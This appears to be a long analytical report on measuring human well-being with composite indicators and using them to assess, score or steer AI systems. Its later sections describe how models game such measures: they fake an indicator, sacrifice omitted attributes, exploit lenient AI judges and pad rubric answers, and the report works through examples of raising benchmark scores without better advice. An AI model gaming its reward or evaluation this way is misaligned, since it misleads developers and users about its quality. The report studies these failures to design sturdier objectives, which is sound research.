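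A lack of scandals is more reassuring when manipulation is more likely to be detected. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an index has been seriously manipulated. If such manipulation would come to light 80 per cent of the time, hearing of none lowers that probability to 17 per cent. If it would come to light only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate for the HDI, but the Doing Business case doesn't suggest that it is high.

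The two indices differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't settle which explanation matters most. Doing Business had higher stakes, relied more on judgements about laws that could change every year, and came from an institution that was negotiating with the countries it ranked. Any of these differences could explain its troubles. The African data separate the causes better, because the payment rules changed while much else stayed the same, but they concern individual statistics rather than an index.

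Researchers could learn more by watching a country whose stakes change, such as Brunei with its top-ten target. If its official enrolment figures began to rise above those from household surveys, while figures for average adult schooling showed no similar gap, this would point to gaming that low stakes had previously prevented. If the official and survey figures continued to agree, the case would be stronger that something other than low stakes restrains gaming.

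One such restraint is that governments have to act through people. Changing China's score took a series of meetings and the cooperation of staff who knew it was wrong. Many were afraid of losing their jobs, and some on short contracts also feared losing the right to stay in the United States, yet somebody eventually reported it. An AI system that raised an index by its own actions would not need people to cooperate, so the rarity of known scandals among governments is weak evidence of how it would behave.

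## AI proposals that use several well-being indicators

A company with a chatbot that advises people about debt could use well-being indicators in three ways. It could assess the chatbot's effects on customers by surveying them before and after they use it, to see whether they owe less, sleep better and argue less at home. It could score the chatbot's answers to a set of test questions by how well they would support a good life, without involving any customers. Or it could steer the chatbot by making the indicators part of the objective that its training maximises.

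A bad indicator can do more damage in some of these uses than in others. If the survey asks the wrong questions, the company learns little, but the chatbot isn't trained to exploit the mistake. If the same questions supply the training objective, the chatbot will tend to learn whatever raises the survey scores. An indicator used for scoring can also quickly become a training objective, since a developer who can grade answers automatically can train a model to get better grades.

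### IEEE 7010 and the assessment of products

In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010 to help organisations assess their products. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in their paper *IEEE 7010*, describe the standard as the first international one for assessing how AI affects well-being. They belonged to the group that wrote the standard, so their account is not independent.

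The document is a recommended practice, and following it is voluntary. In IEEE's terms that is stronger than a guide, which describes what an organisation can do, and weaker than a full standard, which sets out what it must do. An organisation that follows it carries out five activities:

1. It describes the system, the people who use it and anyone else it may affect, and asks those people what good or harm they expect.
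2. It chooses indicators from twelve domains and puts them on a dashboard, with a note of where each one came from and why it is there.
3. It collects data before people use the system and again afterwards, and also from similar people outside the group.
4. It analyses the changes and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process with better indicators and data.

The standard's domains are affect (moods and emotions), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Seven of them closely match domains in Bhutan's index. The standard draws its indicators from established well-being surveys and statistics, many of which exist only for whole countries. National life expectancy, for example, can't be used to measure how a chatbot affects its 5,000 users, so the standard lets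 organisations adapt the indicators.

Because the third activity includes a comparison group, an organisation can use the difference-in-differences method that revealed inflated school enrolment in Africa. Schiff and colleagues accept that changes are hard to attribute to one product, but think organisations should improve the assessment rather than give up on it.

The standard has no total score, so it avoids weights, but like New Zealand's dashboard, it has no rule for judging mixed results. If users worry less about money but see less of their friends, the company can't use the standard to decide whether its product is a success. The company also picks the indicators and measures its own product. Writing down the reasons for each choice makes it harder to select only flattering indicators, but reporting the results to outsiders is optional.

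In 2020 there were no case studies of the standard in use, and Schiff and colleagues offered hypothetical ones about self-driving cars and healthcare robots.

### Well-being in a recommender's objective

*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposed using well-being metrics to steer existing recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each person sees. It examined how platforms could include measures of community well-being in the objectives of their algorithms and of the teams that build them.

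*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a post for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, sets out a process for platforms. A platform first chooses a well-being metric, perhaps from the OECD's Better Life Index or IEEE 7010, and involves the people it will affect. Nobody can compute life satisfaction for a single item, so the platform needs a proxy that it can estimate for anything the system might show. Managers judge the product team by this proxy, and the team may also write it into the algorithm's objective. The platform has to keep reviewing the metric, because people learn to game it and their circumstances change.

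The main example is Facebook, which in 2017 and 2018 began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Research had suggested that people benefit from using social media to talk with friends, and may feel worse if they only scroll. The company surveyed a panel of thousands of people about which content they found meaningful, built a model to predict such interactions, and used the predictions to help rank posts. This objective could still differ from well-being, because interactions that people call meaningful may not improve their lives, and the model may be wrong about which posts lead to them.

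Mark Zuckerberg told investors that a related change to videos had reduced time spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. Facebook had given up some engagement, at least for a while, but this doesn't show that anyone was better off. Stray considered the lack of any public evaluation the effort's biggest weakness. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from leaked internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties posting more outrage to suit the new ranking.

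Facebook added one proxy for well-being, so its change didn't test an objective that combines several. YouTube added at least two measures, "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility", from around 2015, but it has not explained exactly what they are.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) also recommend well-being metrics from public policy, including those in IEEE 7010. They object that platforms tackle one problem at a time, often late, and that the solution to one problem can cause the next. For example, ranking posts by time spent instead of clicks may reduce misleading headlines but increase addiction.

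One proposal is for users to help set objectives from the start. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food-delivery service each helped to build a model of their own preferences. To make decisions, the service combined the models' rankings using a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking and adds them up. This is still an aggregation rule, but it combines the preferences of the people involved instead of indicators that a designer has chosen for them. The project's organisers reported fairer results.

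*Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes recommenders that maximise a long-term measure of collective well-being. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* is more cautious, and warns that metrics can look objective while removing political choices from democratic control.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

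*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. It scores answers in seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness (including life satisfaction), meaning, physical and mental health, financial security, and faith or spirituality.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions, and about 69 per cent have a correct answer. Many come from exams and existing test sets. They ask, for instance, which hormone links obesity to a type of cancer, or what Kant thought morality requires. The others ask for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save money.

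AI models grade the advice. Each judge plays an expert in one dimension, such as a financial professional, and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about a reply. Every question has a weight, and the total becomes a grade from 0 to 100. Each dimension then gets three component scores:

- The objective score is the percentage of correct answers.
- The subjective score is the average grade for advice on the dimension's own questions.
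- The tangential score is the average grade that the dimension's judges give to advice on other subjects, if they consider the reply relevant. When a reply about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, the relationships judge grades it too.

Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of its three components, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean for much the same reason as UNDP, so that a high score in one area would not hide a low score in another.

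OpenAI's o3 came first among the 28 models they tested:

| Dimension | Objective | Subjective | Tangential | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 80 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Relationships | 69 | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Happiness | 89 | 56 | 63 | 68 |
| Meaning | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| Health | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Finances | 94 | 89 | 80 | 88 |
| Faith | 74 | 43 | 25 | 43 |

For Faith, the first level of the calculation is

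(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) = 43.0

and the second level gives the overall score:

(87 × 79 × 68 × 66 × 83 × 88 × 43)^(1/7) = 71.6

This rounds to the published 72. All 28 models scored below 90, the target that Hilliard and colleagues set and describe as somewhat arbitrary. Newer models have since replaced those they tested, so the scores are now more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a chatbot.

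### What Faith does to the score

Without Faith, o3's overall score would be 78.0, the geometric mean of its other six scores. Including Faith therefore lowers the score by about six points. Faith affects the ranking much less, because every model scored poorly on it, between 26 and 43. The top three models would keep their order without it.

The effect on incentives is larger. In a geometric mean of seven scores, a small gain in one dimension raises the total by

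gain × overall score ÷ (7 × that dimension's score)

An extra point therefore counts for more where a model is weak. o3 scores 43 for Faith and 88 for Finances, so one more Faith point adds about as much as two more Finance points (88 ÷ 43 = 2.05). The differences are larger among the components, where an extra point on o3's tangential score for Faith (25) adds nearly four times as much as one on its objective score for Finances (94).

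A geometric mean still lets a model make up for poor performance in one dimension with excellence in another, although Hilliard and colleagues claim it cannot. If o3's Faith score fell from 43 to 38, a rise in Finances from 88 to just under 100 would restore its overall score. Their claim overstates the effect of a geometric mean, as the same claim did for the HDI.

A developer could also raise the tangential scores without improving any advice. Judges decide from the reply alone whether it is relevant to their dimension, and the average leaves out replies they consider irrelevant. Suppose the Faith judge finds 20 of a model's replies on other subjects relevant. Five of them average 55 and the other 15 average 15, so the tangential score is 25. If the developer trains the model to leave religion out of those 15 replies, the score rises to 55. This would lift o3's overall score from 71.6 to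 74.4. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a complete answer from one that ignores a relevant dimension.

### What the judges look for

Three of the 25 questions overlap heavily, so the judges count much the same quality three times. A reply gets 3 points for mentioning any principle of the dimension, another 4 for agreeing with at least half of the principles, and another 5 for agreeing with at least three-quarters. Together these make up 12 of the 30.25 points available.

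The formula that converts points into grades uses a maximum of 32.5, but the published weights add up to 30.25. If the judges used those weights, even a perfect reply gets 93, which makes the target of 90 harder to reach than it looks. No model averages more than 92 on the advice questions in any dimension, which is consistent with this limit.

A reply loses 100 points for harmful advice, but grades can't go below zero, so a dangerous reply gets the same grade as a useless one. If o3 gave dangerous advice on one of the about 43 advice questions on finances, its subjective score for Finances would fall by about 2 points and its overall score by less than 0.1, or slightly more if judges for other dimensions also graded the reply. A designer who cared most about avoiding harm would do better to fail any model that gave such advice.

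Nobody has yet shown that the judges' grades match those of human experts, and Hilliard and colleagues list this comparison as future work. They cite research in which AI judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but those judges were not using these 25 questions. One of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, also took the test and scored 6 per cent on the objective questions about character, where guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. A score that far below chance may reflect a problem with the answer format rather than poor moral judgement, but it does not support relying on the model to grade answers about character.

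### Who chose the seven dimensions

Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, directed the research. Six of the dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, who selected things that almost everyone wants. People value five of them for their own sake, and he added the sixth, financial stability, because it helps sustain the others.

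VanderWeele's list did not include Faith. He regarded religious community, like family, work and education, as a pathway to flourishing rather than a main component of it. Gloo and its partners added Faith partly because Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. That finding supports VanderWeele's classification at least as well as theirs, since education also helps people flourish and is not counted as a dimension.

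A better argument for including faith is that many religious people consider their relationship with God a central part of a good life, and an index that omits faith gives it a weight of zero. But including it for everyone gives it a seventh of the total weight for atheists too. The judges also award a point if a reply strongly encourages the user to act in line with the dimension being scored, here faith and spirituality. Another point for respecting diverse values only partly offsets this.

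The benchmark grades text and does not measure anyone's well-being. Hilliard and colleagues say finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require tracking them over time. The score would be the same if someone ignored excellent advice about debt, or followed it and came to depend on the chatbot for every decision.

### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose in *Optimising for Flourishing* that organisations judge AI systems by their effects on people, using a "Return on Flourishing" modelled on return on investment. Two of them work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the third at WTW, a consulting and insurance-broking company.

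Their measure has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Aggregate flourishing, F, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1. The return is the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested:

return on flourishing = ΔF ÷ C

They draw on the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report and the OECD's work. Neither they nor Hilliard and colleagues cite IEEE 7010, so the standard seems to have had little direct influence on these later measures.

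Surveys are too slow and expensive for many companies, so Ruan and colleagues would add data that organisations already hold, such as sickness absence. Such data can be ambiguous. As they point out, absence may rise because people are ill more often or because they find it easier to take leave.

The paper leaves the weights for society to decide. Choosing equal weights would still be a decision, as it is with the policy indices. Harvard University's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* combines physical and mental well-being in one dimension and has a separate dimension for communities. With equal weights, physical and emotional well-being would together receive a sixth of the total weight in the Initiative's list and a third in the paper's.

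The return, which is the gain in flourishing divided by the system's cost, can mislead. It is positive whenever flourishing rises, however much the system costs. It can also be higher for a system that does much less good. A $10,000 trial that raises flourishing by 0.1 points has twice the return of a $1 million programme that raises it by 5 points, although the programme's gain is fifty times as large.

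### A reward formula and five conditions

Ruan and colleagues also suggest including flourishing in the objectives of AI systems, which moves from assessing to steering:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is a conventional goal such as profit, and α and β are weights. In the proposal, β is expected to approach 1 as AI makes goods more abundant, so that flourishing dominates. But the formula doesn't require α and β to add up to 1, so flourishing will dominate only if α also becomes small.

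A hypothetical choice between two designs for a customer-service system shows what the formula allows. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the six dimensions have equal weights.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 80 | 70 |
| Relational well-being | 30 | 60 |
| Financial well-being | 80 | 70 |
| Average of the other four dimensions | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Flourishing, F | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Reward, with α and β both 0.5 | **70.0** | 66.7 |

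Design A wins although it leaves people far more isolated. Design B would win only if β were more than three times α.

Ruan and colleagues want to prevent results like this when organisations decide whether to adopt a system. They say an organisation should ordinarily approve or expand one only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its overall return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
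2. No important dimension falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. It does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

If the minimum for relational well-being were 40, Design A would fail regardless of its profit. Bhutan's screening tool had no such minimum, so a policy could pass despite low marks for equity. Like the test of ranking countries across a range of weights, the fourth condition lets people accept the result without agreeing on exact weights.

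The conditions limit trade-offs but still allow some. With a minimum of 40, gains elsewhere could still outweigh a fall in relational well-being from 90 to 45, unless somebody ruled that loss unacceptable for a particular group. The choice of minimums therefore matters as much as the choice of weights. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help choose both, so that the company deploying the system does not decide alone.

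They illustrate the method with a hypothetical company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs in stages over a year, so it can compare units that already have AI with those still waiting. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, financial security and meaning. This might count as a success in a conventional assessment, but under the five conditions the company would have to redesign the work, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains, and then test it again.

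No organisation has yet tested the measure in a field trial, and nobody has estimated its weights. Ruan and colleagues say that it is not ready to operate autonomously as an AI reward function, and that maximising it must not override people's rights. Yet they conclude that flourishing belongs directly in the objectives of technological systems. These positions are compatible if people check the five conditions before deployment and the formula guides only part of the system's training. But the formula contains no minimums, and Ruan and colleagues do not explain how a system would meet them while it learns.

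### Many centres of oversight

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI to support human flourishing, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. The group includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, has mostly focused on preventing harm and also needs a programme that helps people live well.

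No single definition of flourishing is likely to fit everybody. Some philosophers identify it with happiness, others with getting what one wants, goods such as friendship and knowledge, or virtue. What helps a child may not help an adult, and people's values change during their lives. An AI system that promotes one definition can become paternalistic even if its designers mean well.

Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that others impose. Someone who asks an assistant to help them stop gambling has given it a reason to refuse if they later ask for betting odds. A company that steers all its users away from gambling to raise a well-being score does not have their agreement, even if the score does rise.

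Under one proposal, called polycentric governance, many legitimate bodies would oversee AI systems, and no single institution would set the values for all of them. Developers would make general models as adaptable as possible, and communities, organisations and users would adjust them. During training, developers could keep separate objectives for traits such as honesty and helpfulness instead of merging them into one number.

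Letting each community use its own measure of well-being limits how far a mistake can spread. If one community adopts a poor measure, others can keep using theirs and may notice the difference. But this leaves conflicts within each community unresolved. A school, a parent and a pupil could have different but legitimate views about how an AI tutor should balance exam results against free time, and the tutor still has to decide whether to suggest another exercise.

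Laukkonen and colleagues also criticise the Flourishing AI Benchmark for testing only single exchanges. They would follow users over time to see whether an assistant builds users' skills or makes them dependent. Because such studies are difficult at scale, they suggest short-term signs of later flourishing, such as whether users feel more autonomous, more competent and closer to other people. These are proxies too, and an assistant could probably raise people's sense of competence just by praising them. A better sign, which they also propose, is whether an assistant helps someone complete a task while teaching them to do it alone. A researcher could check this by testing whether the person can do the task without the assistant.

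The paper sets out a research programme and does not test whether systems built this way would improve people's lives. Letting users choose also has the same limit as in the Better Life Index. A developer who lets communities adjust a model still decides its default behaviour and how much they can change.

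## Whether more indicators make exploitation harder

Employers faced a version of this question long before AI designers did, because they too want more than they can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job. The result gives some support to using several indicators, but it also shows where that approach fails.

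### Paying for some tasks and not others

Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but critics thought teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect what the tests left out, such as creative thinking.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work, so even without a bonus they will do that much and divide their effort however the employer asks.

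Suppose a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The owner does best to pay no bonus for finishing on time. With any bonus, the builder earns more for no extra work by shifting time from care to speed, and so spends every hour on speed. Without one, the builder has no reason to refuse to divide the time as the owner wants.

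This result is extreme because the model lets the builder swap freely between the two kinds of effort. If one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the first can raise both. For example, teaching children to read may well help them think. More generally, the case for rewarding a task weakens as the tasks competing with it for time become harder to measure. This is probably the best theoretical argument for an objective with several indicators, since a good measure of the neglected task makes it safer to reward the other.

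But Holmstrom and Milgrom's own remedies mostly involve rewarding less rather than measuring more. An employer can weaken the bonuses or restrict what else people do on company time. It can also split the job, giving one person the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another the rest for a fixed wage. Workers can sometimes manipulate the measure itself. One teacher in South Carolina passed test answers to her pupils to improve her own performance rating. In such cases, the employer has to weigh the waste this causes against the honest effort that the bonus encourages.

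*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both must turn their intentions into terms that someone can implement. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly to AI.

### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when an AI system optimises some of the things people care about and ignores the others. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so the system can't raise all the attributes indefinitely. The designer gives it an objective that includes some of the attributes but never all.

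One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Its value to the designer is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2 and diversity and well-being both start at 6, for a total of 16, and nothing can fall below zero. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system first uses up the spare capacity and then takes resources from the other two. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

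| Attributes in the objective | Where each one ends | Where the others end | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | – | 20.0 |

In this example, each added attribute improves the outcome, and including three of the four makes it better than the starting point. But the omitted attribute ends at zero, which could be disastrous if that attribute is community well-being.

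Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be as low as it can go. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so it would not have finished optimising.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. A large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Suppose the system has reached the highest score it can get while keeping people's welfare above some chosen level. It can still raise its score by sacrificing a little more of the omitted attribute, so welfare at the maximum score must be below that level, whatever level is chosen. The argument is the same whether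 the objective omits one attribute in four or one in a hundred.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The objective has to keep rising with every gain in a rewarded attribute, so the theorem doesn't cover caps or sufficiency thresholds. The system must also optimise fully, and it can't find a new technology that reduces the resources needed for everything. However, the model assumes that the objective measures every included attribute perfectly, which favours the designer.

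Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, reach a similarly discouraging result about when a designer can be sure that raising a proxy will never lower the true reward. If the system can choose any strategy, including random mixtures of strategies, the designer can be sure only in trivial cases, such as a proxy that never changes. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't help. But if the system has only a finite set of strategies, useful safe proxies always exist. Restricting a system's strategies may therefore help even when adding indicators doesn't.

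### Protecting what the list leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to have the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the score is then a real gain for people, but the system has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The second is for people to revise the objective regularly. If the system may destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it doesn't waste resources, people can reward whichever attributes are currently most worth improving for the resources required, and change the list when this is no longer true. In the recommender example, they would reward revenue and engagement while these were low, and stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

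With both remedies, an objective with only two attributes at a time can lead to the best possible outcome if people keep choosing the right two. In this model, regular revision can therefore achieve more than a long fixed list. But to choose the right two, people need to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, even the attributes they find hard to measure. If they knew that much, they would have less need for a proxy.

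### Nine units of effort

An AI system can also fake an indicator. Suppose it has 9 units of effort to divide among three goods. Each unit of honest work produces one unit of a good and raises that good's indicator by 1. The system can also fake the third good's indicator, which raises it by 3 per unit of effort but produces nothing.

The best strategy for the system depends on the aggregation rule:

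| Rule | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3, real | Effort spent faking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the indicators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Lowest indicator | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Threshold of 3 for each indicator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | All met |

When the objective is the sum of the three indicators, the system fakes the third and does nothing else. The geometric mean makes it produce some of the first two goods, because a zero for either would make the whole score zero. Scoring by the lowest indicator gets slightly more real work out of the system. Meeting the thresholds takes only 7 units of effort, so the system leaves 2 unused. Under all four rules, the system produces none of the third good.

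If there is also a fourth good that no indicator measures, the first three rules leave no effort for it. The thresholds leave 2 units, which the objective gives no reason to use on the fourth good or on anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder would use the spare time as the owner wished. An AI system might do the same if earlier training had given it that habit.

More indicators of the third good could stop the faking, but only if they fail in different ways. If the objective sums the goods, measures the third by the average of its indicators, and faking raises only one of them, a unit of faking adds 1.5 to the score with two indicators, 1 with three, and 0.75 with four. A unit of honest work adds 1, so faking is less effective than honest work only with four or more indicators. Two would be enough if the objective used the lower indicator instead of the average. But if the same trick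 raises every indicator, a unit of faking adds 3 regardless of how many there are.

### Several reward models at once

Researchers have tested a similar idea on language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which ones they prefer. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Researchers can instead combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, hoping that the models won't all make the same mistake.

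Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to provide a "true" score for comparison. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

The researchers combined the five models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four of the models give a bad answer 3 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 8, while all five give a decent answer 3.5. The bad answer wins on the average, 4 to 3.5. The decent answer wins on the lowest score, 3.5 to 3, and on the average minus half the variance, 3.5 to 2.

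In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and chose the one with the highest score. The lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty led to no visible exploitation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With such labels, the ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 75 per cent compared with a single reward model.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced exploitation, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance. The ensemble let them optimise harder before the score became misleading.

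Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found clearer limits to combining reward models. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when each member had its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. But even these ensembles could be exploited in some ways, because all their members made similar mistakes and the same trick could raise every score.

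Zihao Wang and colleagues took a different approach in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They transform each reward before adding it to the others, so that improvements count for less once an answer is already good. The transformed reward is

log σ(r − reference), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Suppose one answer is 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 below it for harmlessness, while another is 1 point above on both. A plain sum gives both answers 2. The transformed sums are −2.15 and −0.63, so the balanced answer scores higher. In experiments on training models to be both helpful and harmless, adding the transformed rewards worked better than adding the untransformed ones. Like a geometric mean, though, the transformed sum discourages neglecting one goal more than it discourages faking a good score on it.

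### Dozens of criteria and one judge

Since 2025 many researchers have trained language models with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria written for a particular question. One criterion might be whether an answer about chest pain mentions calling an ambulance. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. A rubric is therefore a composite index of an answer's quality, and how well rubrics resist exploitation is some of the best available evidence about objectives that combine several indicators.

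Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on thousands of medical and scientific questions. A sample of their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question. They trained one version with a weak judge and another with a stronger one. A panel of three leading AI models then checked the judges' decisions.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on the medical questions. Rewards kept rising too, although more and more of the new points were undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Often the judge had credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, or that only implied what the criterion required it to state.

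A more accurate judge didn't solve the other problem, the rubrics' omissions. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong judge to the original model. A panel of judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when using the rubrics, but the same panel preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without them.

| Quality of the answers, on a 7-point scale | Change after training |
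|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model met more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this, although Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't prove the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each version only once, and the panel consisted of AI models instead of doctors.

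The same judge also scores all the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, random noise, and a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Averaging 26 scores would shrink independent errors to about a fifth of their usual size, but it wouldn't shrink a bias that affects all 26 equally. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has a similar weakness, since its judges score each piece of advice with the same 25 questions.

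### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the aggregation rule by training a small language model on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria, then repeating the training with other ways of combining them. A separate AI judge measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the share of weighted points the model earned on a medical benchmark's detailed criteria. Appropriateness was its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

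| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points but halved appropriateness. The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case.

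The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of rewording an answer. A model could therefore gain more than 6 points by naming an extra item and leaving out the most important advice. The sum in the effort example rewards faking for the same reason, because easy points count as much as hard ones.

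In the grouped version, a group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Suppose a group has three criteria and the answer meets one. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the other two, the group counts 81 per cent of the time. If each chance is 10 per cent, it counts only 1 per cent of the time. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds little to the expected score when the model is unlikely to meet the others. Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

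The best-scoring version also rewrote the groups and gave each one a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer raised its score by 0.3 points under the sum but lowered it by 5.8 under this version. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion, so the results don't show that strict all-or-nothing rules are best. The important change seems to be that the model can no longer collect points for each criterion separately.

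The judge also gave a single overall score after reading the whole checklist, much as a minister might use a dashboard, and this score did as well as the groups. This suggests that using judgement can prevent some of the exploitation that a fixed sum allows. But nobody can inspect how the judge weighed the items against each other, and a system trained against the judge for long enough may learn what the judge tends to reward.

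Changing the weights made no difference in this test, although the misweighting argument implies that better weights should reduce the damage. But the researchers tried only one alternative set, and no set of weights would stop a model from making up for missing advice with enough easy points.

All the trained versions in the table scored far below the original model on appropriateness. Another version, which learned by imitating example answers instead of maximising a reward, scored 66.3, above the original. The original resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder on a fixed wage, because it did reasonably well on things nobody was rewarding until it was rewarded for something else. But the original also had the lowest coverage, so someone who wanted fuller answers might accept some loss of appropriateness. Points from different groups still added up, with two to five groups per question,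 so the groups reduced the ways the model could trade one thing for another but didn't eliminate them.

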